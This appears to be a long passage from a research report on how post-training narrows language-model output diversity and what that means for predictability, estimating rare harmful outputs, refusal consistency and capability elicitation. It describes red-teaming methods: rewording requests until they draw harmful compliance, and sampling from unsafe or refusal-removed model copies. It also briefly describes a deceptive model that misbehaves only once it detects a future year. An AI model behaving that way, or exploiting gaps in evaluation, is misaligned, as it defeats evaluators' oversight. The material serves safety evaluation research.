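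The same researchers made a base model's branching factor drop quickly, without any training, by starting its response with a short phrase in the style of an aligned model, such as "Sure". They suggest that post-training steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already has. They could also raise the branching factor by inserting unexpected text. If post-training does work this way, an aligned model is predictable mainly in contexts like those it was trained on, and testers who use only ordinary prompts will overestimate its consistency.

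#### When predictability is a weakness

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 base models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions of each on tasks where being predictable is a disadvantage. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, every post-trained version strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own version, Llama-Instruct, chose it most of the time. By a standard statistical measure, the post-trained models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as the base models' answers. The base models also chose 7 most often, but only by a small margin, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference, as the formula for the optimum would predict.

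When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in a row, the totals for each number became misleadingly even because the post-trained models avoided repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually contain about three repeats, as the base models' sequences did, but the post-trained models most often produced none. They had learned what people think randomness looks like, and they would have scored well on a test that only counted how often each number appeared.

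The models then played games against a program that could read their probabilities and always chose the best reply to their most likely move. In rock paper scissors, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 49 percent of rounds and Llama-Instruct lost 67 percent. In a hiding game with seven places, where a perfectly random player would survive 86 percent of searches, the base model survived 76 percent and Llama-Instruct 31 percent. The base model did best in every game test at both model sizes.

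These games are simple, and an agent that needs a random choice can call a random number generator. Real opponents also rarely see a model's probabilities, though they can estimate them by sampling. Still, the results complicate the claim that predictability is safe, because consistent behaviour helps anyone trying to anticipate the model, whether an auditor or someone bargaining against it.

### Which stage removes diversity

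Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made the most detailed comparison so far. They tested 13 checkpoints of the open model family Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters. The 15 tasks ranged from arithmetic and programming to summaries, stories and contested questions of value. They sampled 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

Their main measure uses a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists, and diversity is the average distance between the lists. The commenter on the Conjecture post had recommended a similar measure. They also used these distances to calculate an effective number of answers.

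The checkpoints belong to three lines of training, all from one base model:

- Think learned to reason at length before answering. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models.
- Instruct answers directly. It started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint and then trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Its developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model, in six versions with different rewards.

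The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The effective number of answers among the 16 samples fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. It fell from 6.9 to 2.6 for stories, and from 4.6 to 1.6 for questions from PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects.

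Temperature does not explain the gap. The base model's developers recommend a temperature of 1.0, and using 0.6 instead reduced its diversity by only 11 percent. If anything, the lower temperature means the comparison slightly understates how much diversity post-training removed.

#### The role of the training data

Think and Instruct went through the same three stages with different data, and they lost diversity at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep early loss to its two teachers, whose answers resembled each other. Instruct's broader data restored a median 40 percent of the diversity that Think's fine-tuning had removed, but DPO then removed much of what had been restored.

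The comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of the training data. Instruct began from a model that had already lost some diversity, and its examples differed from Think's in both format and source. Both lines ended with about a third of the base model's diversity, so in this family the data affected when diversity was lost much more than how much remained. A developer who only broadened the fine-tuning examples might lose the added diversity at the next training stage.

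The 93 percent that RL-Zero kept is surprising because its developers used no KL penalty, and the mathematical optimum without one is total collapse. RL-Zero kept this much partly because most of these runs changed the model very little. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, the base model got 56 percent right at the first attempt, the RL-Zero versions 50 to 61 percent, and Think 93 percent. Judges preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, as one would expect if training had not affected the stories.

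A longer training run on programming provides stronger evidence. It raised the model's first-attempt score on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, from 1.6 to 66.5 percent, while the model's programs on this test remained about as varied overall as the base model's. Reinforcement learning can therefore greatly improve a model without an overall loss of diversity, at least on this test.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers were alike because the model reasons before answering. They suppressed the reasoning and concluded that diversity did not recover on any task. Their scores mostly support this conclusion, but not for summaries. Without reasoning, summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles became more than twice as varied, and the share that a judge preferred to the reference summaries fell from 98 to 50 percent. The extra variety may therefore have come largely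 from worse writing.

### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

A model can lose diversity by making fewer kinds of mistakes or by giving fewer kinds of good answers. Supporters of narrowing have the first in mind, and critics the second. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tests where a program can check each answer.

They calculated diversity twice, first among all 16 answers to a problem and then among only the correct ones. If the base model's correct answers were already nearly identical and its variety came from errors, post-training that removed the errors would sharply reduce the first figure and leave the second unchanged. If post-training made the correct answers more alike, the second figure would fall too. Dividing the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers gives the share of the lost diversity that comes from correct answers becoming more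 alike.

The table does this for the finished Instruct model, using the distances that Karouzos and colleagues report. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, and MBPP contains basic programming problems.

| Test | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
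| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

In their text, Karouzos and colleagues report 83 percent for IFEval, 57 to 64 percent for mathematics and under 10 percent for HumanEval. They report 38 percent for MBPP, but their own distances give 62 percent. They may have swapped the two components, since 38 and 62 add up to 100.

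On five of the six tests, most of the lost diversity was among correct answers. HumanEval is the only test where the removal of errors explains nearly all of the loss, and its figure is the least reliable. A problem counts toward the second calculation only if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts. The base model rarely solved HumanEval problems, so its correct programs come from a few problems, probably easy ones with one obvious solution. A comparison limited to problems that both models could solve would be fairer.

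Even when a model loses a large share of its diversity, the absolute loss can be small. On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers amounted to only 1.7 effective answers, and the finished models' amounted to between 1.3 and 1.6. Most users who want the answer to an arithmetic problem would not mind this loss. The drop was larger on IFEval, where the prompts leave room for choice, with the effective number falling from 3.2 to a little over 2.

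#### What the lost answers were worth

One practical use of diversity is voting, in which a system samples several answers and returns the most common one. With 16 votes, the base model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56 to 80 percent, while Think's rose by only 0.4 points because its answers nearly always agreed. Think was still far more accurate, with 93 percent of its first attempts correct. But agreement among samples is weaker evidence of correctness in a model with less diverse output, because its samples would also agree when it was wrong.

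On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the base model's first answer was right on 10 percent of the questions, compared with 8.6 percent for Think and 8.1 percent for Instruct. At least one of 16 answers was right on 28.5 percent of the questions for the base model and on about 19 percent for the two finished models. Post-training made the answers much more consistent but no more truthful, and it removed some of the true ones. On the mathematics tests, by contrast, the finished models found a right answer within 16 attempts at least about as often as the base model.

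Consistency makes a system safer and more dependable when post-training has made the usual answer correct, as in the arithmetic results. But it harms safety when the usual answer is a popular falsehood, as in the misconception results, because the system spreads the falsehood and asking again is less likely to reveal the error.

### Evidence that aligned models are diverse enough

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety among useless outputs should not count as diversity. They gave Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task specified an input and let the model decide what the program should do with it. A program was valid if it ran without errors on every test input, and two valid programs counted as different if they produced different outputs. They also tested the models on 100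 story prompts, using a language model to judge quality and similarity.

Preference-trained models were often less diverse by ordinary measures. When only good outputs were counted, they were more diverse than either base models or models with supervised fine-tuning alone. Suppose a base model and a preference-trained model each write 100 programs. Ten of the base model's programs run, and all 10 are different. Eighty of the preference-trained model's programs run, but they include only 40 distinct programs. The preference-trained model's working programs repeat one another more, but a user gets four times as many distinct ones.

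This agrees with the Olmo 3 results. Shypula and colleagues also found that preference-trained models produced less varied valid programs, but the larger number of valid programs more than made up for it. The total number of good outputs is what matters for collecting ideas, but comparing independent solutions to detect an error requires good solutions that differ from each other.

The size of the advantage in programming is hard to interpret because the scoring counts a working program and a broken one as fully different. A model that always wrote the same program, but with a bug half the time, would therefore score about 0.5 out of 1. The story scores do not have this problem, but they depend on one model's judgment of quality and similarity.

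#### Comparison with people

Base models may be the wrong standard for diversity, since some of their variety is noise. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares four small instruction-tuned models, two Qwen and two Gemma, with human populations. It divides the chance that two of a model's answers match, or their average similarity, by the same quantity for people. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people.

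On three large opinion surveys, the researchers asked each model to answer as a member of a particular demographic group. Three of the four models had ratios of human to model diversity between 1.6 and 2.9, so they had between a third and two thirds of the human diversity. The fourth model's ratio was close to 1. On programming problems, both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers and both Qwen models were more varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four.

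Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may be mistakes. The human programs in the comparison had all passed the problem's tests, but the models' programs only had to parse as Python. The study also started with models that were already post-trained, so it shows that such models are not always less varied than people, but not whether post-training had made them less varied.

Its most useful finding for developers is that supervised fine-tuning on human answers corrected the imbalance in both directions. With more than about 3,000 survey responses, every model came within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer responses could make the imbalance worse. The Qwen model that had started closest to human diversity lost more than half of its diversity on one survey before it recovered. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest single loss of diversity in Olmo 3, but it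 can also restore diversity if the examples come from many people instead of two models.

### Scale, metrics and harm

These experiments used models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the best current systems. Researchers have little choice, because leading developers seldom give outsiders access to their base models. In 2023, commenters on the Conjecture post complained that OpenAI was withdrawing the base model behind text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Larger models may not avoid the loss of diversity. In West and Potts's test with single random numbers, the outputs of every 70-billion-parameter model were further from uniform than those of its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

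Two metrics also gave opposite results for the same stories. Olmo 3's diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in Think, while its diversity of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Some of that rise may be because the base model tends to get stuck in repetitive loops, which leaves it with few distinct phrases.

Measuring the distance between answers' meanings can also miss disagreement. On PRISM, Think lost 78 percent of its diversity by that measure. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to estimate how often two answers contradict each other, with scores above 1 indicating more contradiction than agreement. That score hardly changed between the base model (1.09) and Think (1.04), but fell to 0.95 in Instruct. Think may still have been taking opposite positions in similar language, or it may have been incoherent, and the researchers could not tell which. For someone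 worried that models impose one opinion on millions of users, the difference between real disagreement and incoherence matters most.

None of these studies measured harm. They prompted models for numbers, stories, solutions and opinions, and the closest they came to harmful outputs was wrong answers. Errors are a poor substitute for harm, because working malware would count as a correct program and a refusal to write it would count as a failure. To find out whether narrowing removes harmful answers or acceptable ones, researchers would have to repeat the Olmo 3 comparison on dangerous requests and sort the answers by harm instead of correctness. They would also need many more samples, because 16 samples would nearly always miss a rare harmful answer.

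## Repeated sampling of harmful outputs

Supporters of narrowing claim that it makes behaviour predictable and harmful outputs rarer. Testing either claim takes many samples. The pass@k formula applies to harm as well as to success. If each answer is harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful answer among n is

1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on n times p, the expected number of harmful answers.

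| Probability per answer | 100 answers | 10,000 answers | 1 million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

If each answer has a one-in-a-billion chance of being harmful, a model that gives a billion answers a day has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one harmful answer each day and a 99.9 percent chance each week. By the same formula, if a test of n answers finds no harmful ones, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the probability of a harmful answer is below about 3/n. A test of a thousand answers with no harmful ones is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3 percent, or three million harmful answers a day for the same model.

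Real requests differ in how likely they are to get a harmful answer. If request i has probability pᵢ of getting one, the chance of at least one harmful answer across n requests is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With many requests, this chance can be large even if every pᵢ is small.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small aligned models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test. None of the requests used tricks to get around refusals. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it would help a malicious user, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

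| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The Olmo model is the Instruct version, which kept only about a third of its base model's diversity on ordinary tasks. It answered one of the 313 requests harmfully under greedy decoding and about 56 of them at least once in 10,000 samples. Post-training therefore left harmful answers in the tail at rates far above the 2 in 100 billion that a wide reward gap would give in theory. The other requests, more than four fifths of the total, produced no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so the rate for each is probably below 3 in 10,000.

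The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of answers, so sample size may not explain the whole gap. The greedy column also shows a benefit of removing variety, since users who typed these exact requests into a service that used only greedy decoding would nearly always get harmless answers.

#### Errors by the judge

A judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated samples, just as a model's do. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request it would report at least one harmful answer for 63 percent of requests, even from a perfectly safe model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests. A search for refusal phrases flagged at least one answer as harmful for every request, while two other scorers did so for 80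 and 50 percent of requests. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they put the figure at about 42 percent.

The Olmo result limits how much of the table judge errors can explain. If the judge's false-alarm rate were the same for all five models, it could not exceed about 1 in 50,000 answers, because otherwise the judge would have flagged more of Olmo's requests. That rate would account for only 18 percentage points of Llama 3.1's 74 percent. But a judge may make more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's, so the exact percentages remain uncertain.

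#### Changes in the safety ranking

With few samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B. After about 1,000 samples per request, Llama gave harmful answers to more requests than Qwen, and at 10,000 the gap was ten percentage points. A developer choosing between the two could reach opposite conclusions depending on how many samples they took.

However, neither test shows which model does more harm. Counting the requests that get at least one harmful answer doesn't measure how often a model answers harmfully. Suppose one model always answers 5 of 313 requests harmfully and never fails on the others, while another answers three quarters of the requests harmfully once in 1,000 attempts. The second model looks much worse after 10,000 samples per request, but only 0.075 percent of its answers are harmful, against 1.6 percent for the first. The share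 of harmful answers matters most for ordinary users, but the number of requests that can ever get a harmful answer matters more when a single one would be catastrophic.

### What happens when users reword a request

Angell and colleagues also asked xAI's Grok-3 for 25 plain paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to get around refusals. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests, which left 309. The paraphrases often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's probability rose from about one in 8 million with the original wording to 28 percent with the worst paraphrase.

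They confirmed the effect by ordinary sampling on 100 requests, with 100 answers to each version. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the requests in their original wording and to 61 percent in their worst paraphrase. The figures were 17 and 64 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 5 and 31 percent for Phi-4. These results use the worst of 25 paraphrases, so a typical rewording would have a smaller effect. But a large population of users will try far more than 25 wordings, even without trying to find one that produces harmful answers.

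This is strong evidence that consistency on one prompt does not guarantee predictable behaviour. A model can refuse one wording millions of times in a row and comply with a paraphrase in one attempt out of four. Supervised fine-tuning produced consistency across openings for random digits and dice, but that consistency evidently does not extend to every harmful request.

### Estimating the probability of rarer outputs

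Ten thousand samples can't reliably detect a probability of one in a million, and testing every wording with millions of samples would cost too much. Importance sampling makes the problem manageable by drawing answers from a different model, in which harmful answers are common, and then correcting for the difference. Let P(x) be the probability that the model under test gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the second model gives it. Set h(x) to 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. For k answers drawn from the second model, the estimate is

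(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

For example, suppose the model under test gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the second model gives it half the time. Of 500 answers from the second model, about 250 are harmful. Each is weighted by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and the sum of the weights divided by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. If the 500 answers came from the model under test instead, they would include no harmful answers 95 percent of the time.

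Angell and colleagues used deliberately unsafe versions of the models as the second model. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless questions, and the reduction in samples was largest where the failures were rarest.

The main danger is that the unsafe version fails in different ways from the model under test. Suppose the model under test gives harmful answer A once in 100,000 attempts and harmful answer B nine times in 100,000, a total of one in 10,000. The unsafe version gives A half the time and B once in a million. A test of 1,000 samples from the unsafe version will almost certainly include A but not B, so the estimate will be about a tenth of the true rate. The formula is correct on average because the rare test that includes B gives a huge overestimate,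 but an evaluator who runs the test once will usually conclude that the model is safer than it is.

This problem is hard to check for at very low probabilities, where it matters most. Ten thousand ordinary samples cannot confirm an estimate far below one in 10,000, and some of Angell's estimates are much lower, including one of about 5 in a trillion. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by constructing more than 300 test events whose probabilities they could establish independently, down to one in a billion. They trained a copy of the model to produce each event more often, while penalizing it for departing too far from the original.

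In the family of events that was easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, even counting the training of the copy. With only 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, 95 percent of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, which is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. However, the easily verified events were things like whether particular tokens appeared, and the larger of the two test models had only 2.6 billion parameters. Harmful advice can take many more forms than a chosen token, so it is harder to build a copy that covers them all.

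Another approach extrapolates from blends of two models. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, combined Qwen 3 4B with a version that had lost its tendency to refuse. They measured harmful compliance in blends where it was common and extended the trend to the unmodified model. They tested this on requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row. With up to 30 times fewer samples, the method matched ordinary sampling at identifying which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, and it did better than importance sampling. The method assumes that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls linearly as the blend approaches the original model, a pattern they observed but did not derive.

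### Forecasting from smaller tests

Developers also need to know how a model will respond to requests they have not tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* from the most dangerous queries in a small test. They estimate each query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if no sampled answer shows it, and examine how the highest probabilities rise with the number of queries.

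Suppose the most dangerous query in a hundred typically has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The most dangerous query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7 percent. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

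They tested the forecasts on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe system. They also confirmed that the total risk can be high even when no single query has a high probability of producing a harmful output.

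Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment sampled repeatedly from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and gave useful forecasts for harmful answers in general. When no query in the test had produced a harmful answer more than half the time but one in the larger set did, the method predicted this 75 percent of the time.

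Jones and colleagues assume that future queries will resemble those in the test. That assumption is risky because, as the paraphrase results show, small changes in wording can alter the probabilities enormously. Developers also usually choose test prompts for their difficulty or severity rather than for how often users send them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers address this part of the problem by simulating realistic traffic.

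### How consistently models refuse

The studies so far look for rare failures, but predictability also depends on whether a model usually answers the same request in the same way. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four aligned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge classified the answers as refusal, partial help or compliance. A request "flipped" if its five answers at one temperature were not all in the same category. On average, 7.8 percent of requests flipped at a temperature of 0 and 19.4 percent at a temperature of 1.

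Greedy decoding (temperature 0) should produce identical answers, so a flip rate of 7.8 percent is surprising. Small rounding differences on the graphics processors probably account for much of it. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical texts for 73 percent of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18 percent. Some flips also came from the judge, which occasionally gave identical texts different labels. Greedy decoding still cut the flip rate by more than half.

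A single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of the five answers 98.7 percent of the time at a temperature of 0 and 90.3 percent at a temperature of 1. When Larsen pooled all 20 answers across temperatures, agreement was 92.5 percent. These figures somewhat overstate agreement because the single answer also counted toward the majority. More importantly, a model that refuses four times and complies once has a majority of refusals, so a test with high agreement has found the usual answer but may still have missed a rare harmful one.

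In Larsen's results, greater stability also didn't always mean greater safety. Gemma 3 12B was the most stable of the four models but refused the fewest requests, 78.5 percent. Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5 percent, even though it flipped on more requests than any other model across all temperatures combined. Lowering the temperature made the models more consistent, but it didn't make them comply less often. Full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1, the setting with the most variety, perhaps because some answers were less coherent.

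Much of the instability was in disputed cases. Nearly nine in ten copyright requests were highly unstable, but none of the self-harm requests were. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the share of requests that flipped at least once in 20 answers fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. Many flips were therefore between refusal and a cautious partial answer, which is less alarming than a flip between refusal and full help.

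### Erratic and consistent failures

Statisticians split a system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the individual answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 8 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance. Averaging many answers would correct the second model's error but not the first's.

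The same split between bias and variance applies to harmful outputs. Suppose a harmful answer is scored 1 and a harmless one 0, where 0 is the correct result. If a request produces harm with probability p, the average error is p, of which p² comes from bias and p(1 − p) from variance. Variance makes up 99.9 percent of the error when p is one in 1,000, but all of the error is bias when the model gives the harmful answer every time.

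Narrowing that pushes probability toward the most common answer removes harmful answers that a request rarely produces and preserves those it produces consistently. For example, an erratic model might answer each of 1,000 requests harmfully once in 1,000 attempts, while a consistent model always answers one of the requests harmfully and never fails on the rest. Both give harmful answers 0.1 percent of the time. Extreme narrowing would make the erratic model harmless on these requests and leave the consistent model unchanged. It could make a third model worse, since a request that produced a harmful answer 60 percent of the time would produce one every time.

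Consistent failures are easier to find. Trying each of the 1,000 requests once will always expose the consistent model's failure, which developers can then reproduce to check whether a repair has worked. The same test finds no failures in the erratic model 37 percent of the time, and any it does find will usually not recur on a second attempt. Narrowing can therefore help evaluators as well as users if it removes erratic failures and leaves the rest easy to reproduce.

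This advantage depends on testing the right requests, because no number of samples will reveal a failure that occurs only on an input nobody tries. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random testing before then would almost never catch the failure, even though it could be common afterwards. Hilton therefore favours methods that examine a model's internal workings over methods that only sample its outputs.

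#### Errors in long reasoning

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured bias and variance in several reasoning models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers per question and calculated "error-incoherence", the share of a model's error that comes from variance.

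On every task, the variance share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more erratic but about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved its accuracy and in most cases slightly reduced the variance share. Longer reasoning therefore does not always make a model more erratic, and some attempts may run long because the reasoning has already become confused.

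Larger models in the Qwen 3 family made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more erratic on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged, as theory predicts.

These results suggest that narrowing a model's outputs may not make it predictable on long tasks. A model that gives very similar short answers may still reach different outcomes after hundreds of steps. Averaging also helps little once an agent has deleted a file or sent a payment, because it cannot go back and try again.

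Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited because most of the tasks had known right answers and, they believe, sound training goals. They acknowledge that bias could come to dominate if developers trained a capable model toward a badly specified goal. In that case, reducing output diversity would remove the visible variation between outputs but leave the bias, which is more dangerous.

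Post-training may also increase consistent errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed an open model family, Tulu 3, through its training stages and counted the wrong answers it gave with high confidence. These rose from 63 to 258 (0.28 to 1.16 percent) after supervised fine-tuning, while average answer length stayed about the same. The model's probabilities became more concentrated at each stage. The confident errors were factual mistakes rather than dangerous instructions, but they show that narrowing a model's outputs does not simply remove erratic mistakes.

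### Harm before and after post-training

The most direct test of whether narrowing makes harm rarer would be to give a base model and its aligned version the same harmful requests and sample each model thousands of times. No published study appears to have done this. One obstacle is that a base model may continue a request as if it were part of a web page instead of answering it, so the result would depend heavily on how researchers set up the prompt. Jones and colleagues tested two Claude models and their base models, but pooled the results to assess their forecasts and did not compare rates of harm.

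An earlier study, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), ran a similar test on a small scale, using about 1,200 unfinished sentences that tend to lead to offensive text. The researchers sampled five continuations of each sentence at every training stage and recorded the most toxic one. The worst-of-five score rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fell slightly after preference training, but neither change was statistically significant. The researchers attributed the initial rise to toxic text among the preferred answers in the training data. Five samples per sentence are too few to learn much about the tail, but the result does not support the idea that post-training reliably removes the worst outputs.

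*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) is more informative because it covers Olmo 3, the same family for which Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity. It compares average rates of unsafe answers, not rare ones. The measurements show that both the Think and Instruct lines gave fewer unsafe answers than the base model, so post-training did reduce harm overall. But harm and diversity did not fall together at every stage:

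- Instruct's supervised fine-tuning restored some of the diversity that Think had lost, yet unsafe answers fell from 8.9 to 3.0 percent on SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that models should refuse.
- DPO then reduced diversity in both lines, sharply in Instruct, but the rate of unsafe answers rose.

This comparison suggests that the content of the training data matters more for safety than how much training narrows the model's outputs. The evidence is only suggestive, because Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on ordinary tasks, and a model could be narrow on harmful requests and varied elsewhere. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports similar evidence: supervised fine-tuning on reasoning tasks made models substantially more harmful, while RLVR on similar tasks left harmfulness almost unchanged.

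The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 kept most of the base model's diversity but differed in safety. Their rates of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3 percent for the version trained to follow instructions to 55.7 percent for the version trained on general tasks. The general-task version was less safe than the base model.

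## Elicitation experiments and evaluators' practice

Evaluators who test a model for dangerous skills face much the same problem as those who look for rare harmful answers. They want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and critics fear that a narrowed model looks less capable in such tests than it is. A test can miss a skill for several reasons:

- The right answer is in the tail, so ten samples miss it and a thousand find it.
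- The model has learned the answer but practically never writes it, although it may still pick it out of a list.
- The model refuses to answer.

The most obvious effect of reduced output diversity is to make some answers rare, and in extreme cases it could make them practically unobtainable. But a model with varied answers can also refuse, or fail to retrieve something it has learned, so a low score alone doesn't show that reduced diversity is the cause.

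### One attempt or many

Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model solves at least half of 100 hacking tasks. Model A solves 40 of them every time and never solves the rest. Model B solves each of the 100 in one attempt out of ten.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Model B | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |

With one attempt per task, both models stay below the threshold and A looks far more capable. With ten attempts, only B crosses the threshold.

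OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how Astra, released that September, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed on ten long hacking scenarios run by the security company Irregular. Sol solved six of the ten at least once, but its average success rate was 27 percent. It would therefore be above a 50 percent threshold if the developer used the first figure and below it if the developer used the second. Astra solved nine at least once and averaged 59 percent, so its two figures would fall on opposite sides of an 80 percent threshold.

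Extra attempts help less when a model keeps failing the same tasks. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Sol solved 55.9 percent of the problems on the first attempt, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release. If every problem had given Sol the same chance and the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 96 percent within four attempts, but it solved 68.7 percent. About 70 percent of the problems it failed at first were still unsolved after four attempts, and from those failures alone an evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or shows it only rarely.

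The right score to use depends on whether the user can recognize success. Someone attacking a computer can run each attempt and see whether it works, so pass@k measures the danger better. The success rate of a single attempt is more relevant for laboratory advice, because the user may lose weeks to each wrong answer.

It is also unclear how often narrowing lowers pass@k. In the Olmo 3 comparison, the finished models found a right answer to mathematics problems within 16 attempts about as often as the base model, or more often. But base models sometimes overtake versions trained with reinforcement learning when both are given many more attempts.

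### Answers that models recognize but never give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models have more factual knowledge than they express. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they form every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculate

K = pairs with the right answer ranked higher / all pairs

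A model has full knowledge of the answer if K equals 1. The researchers compare two ways of ranking the answers, and the value of K depends on which one they use.

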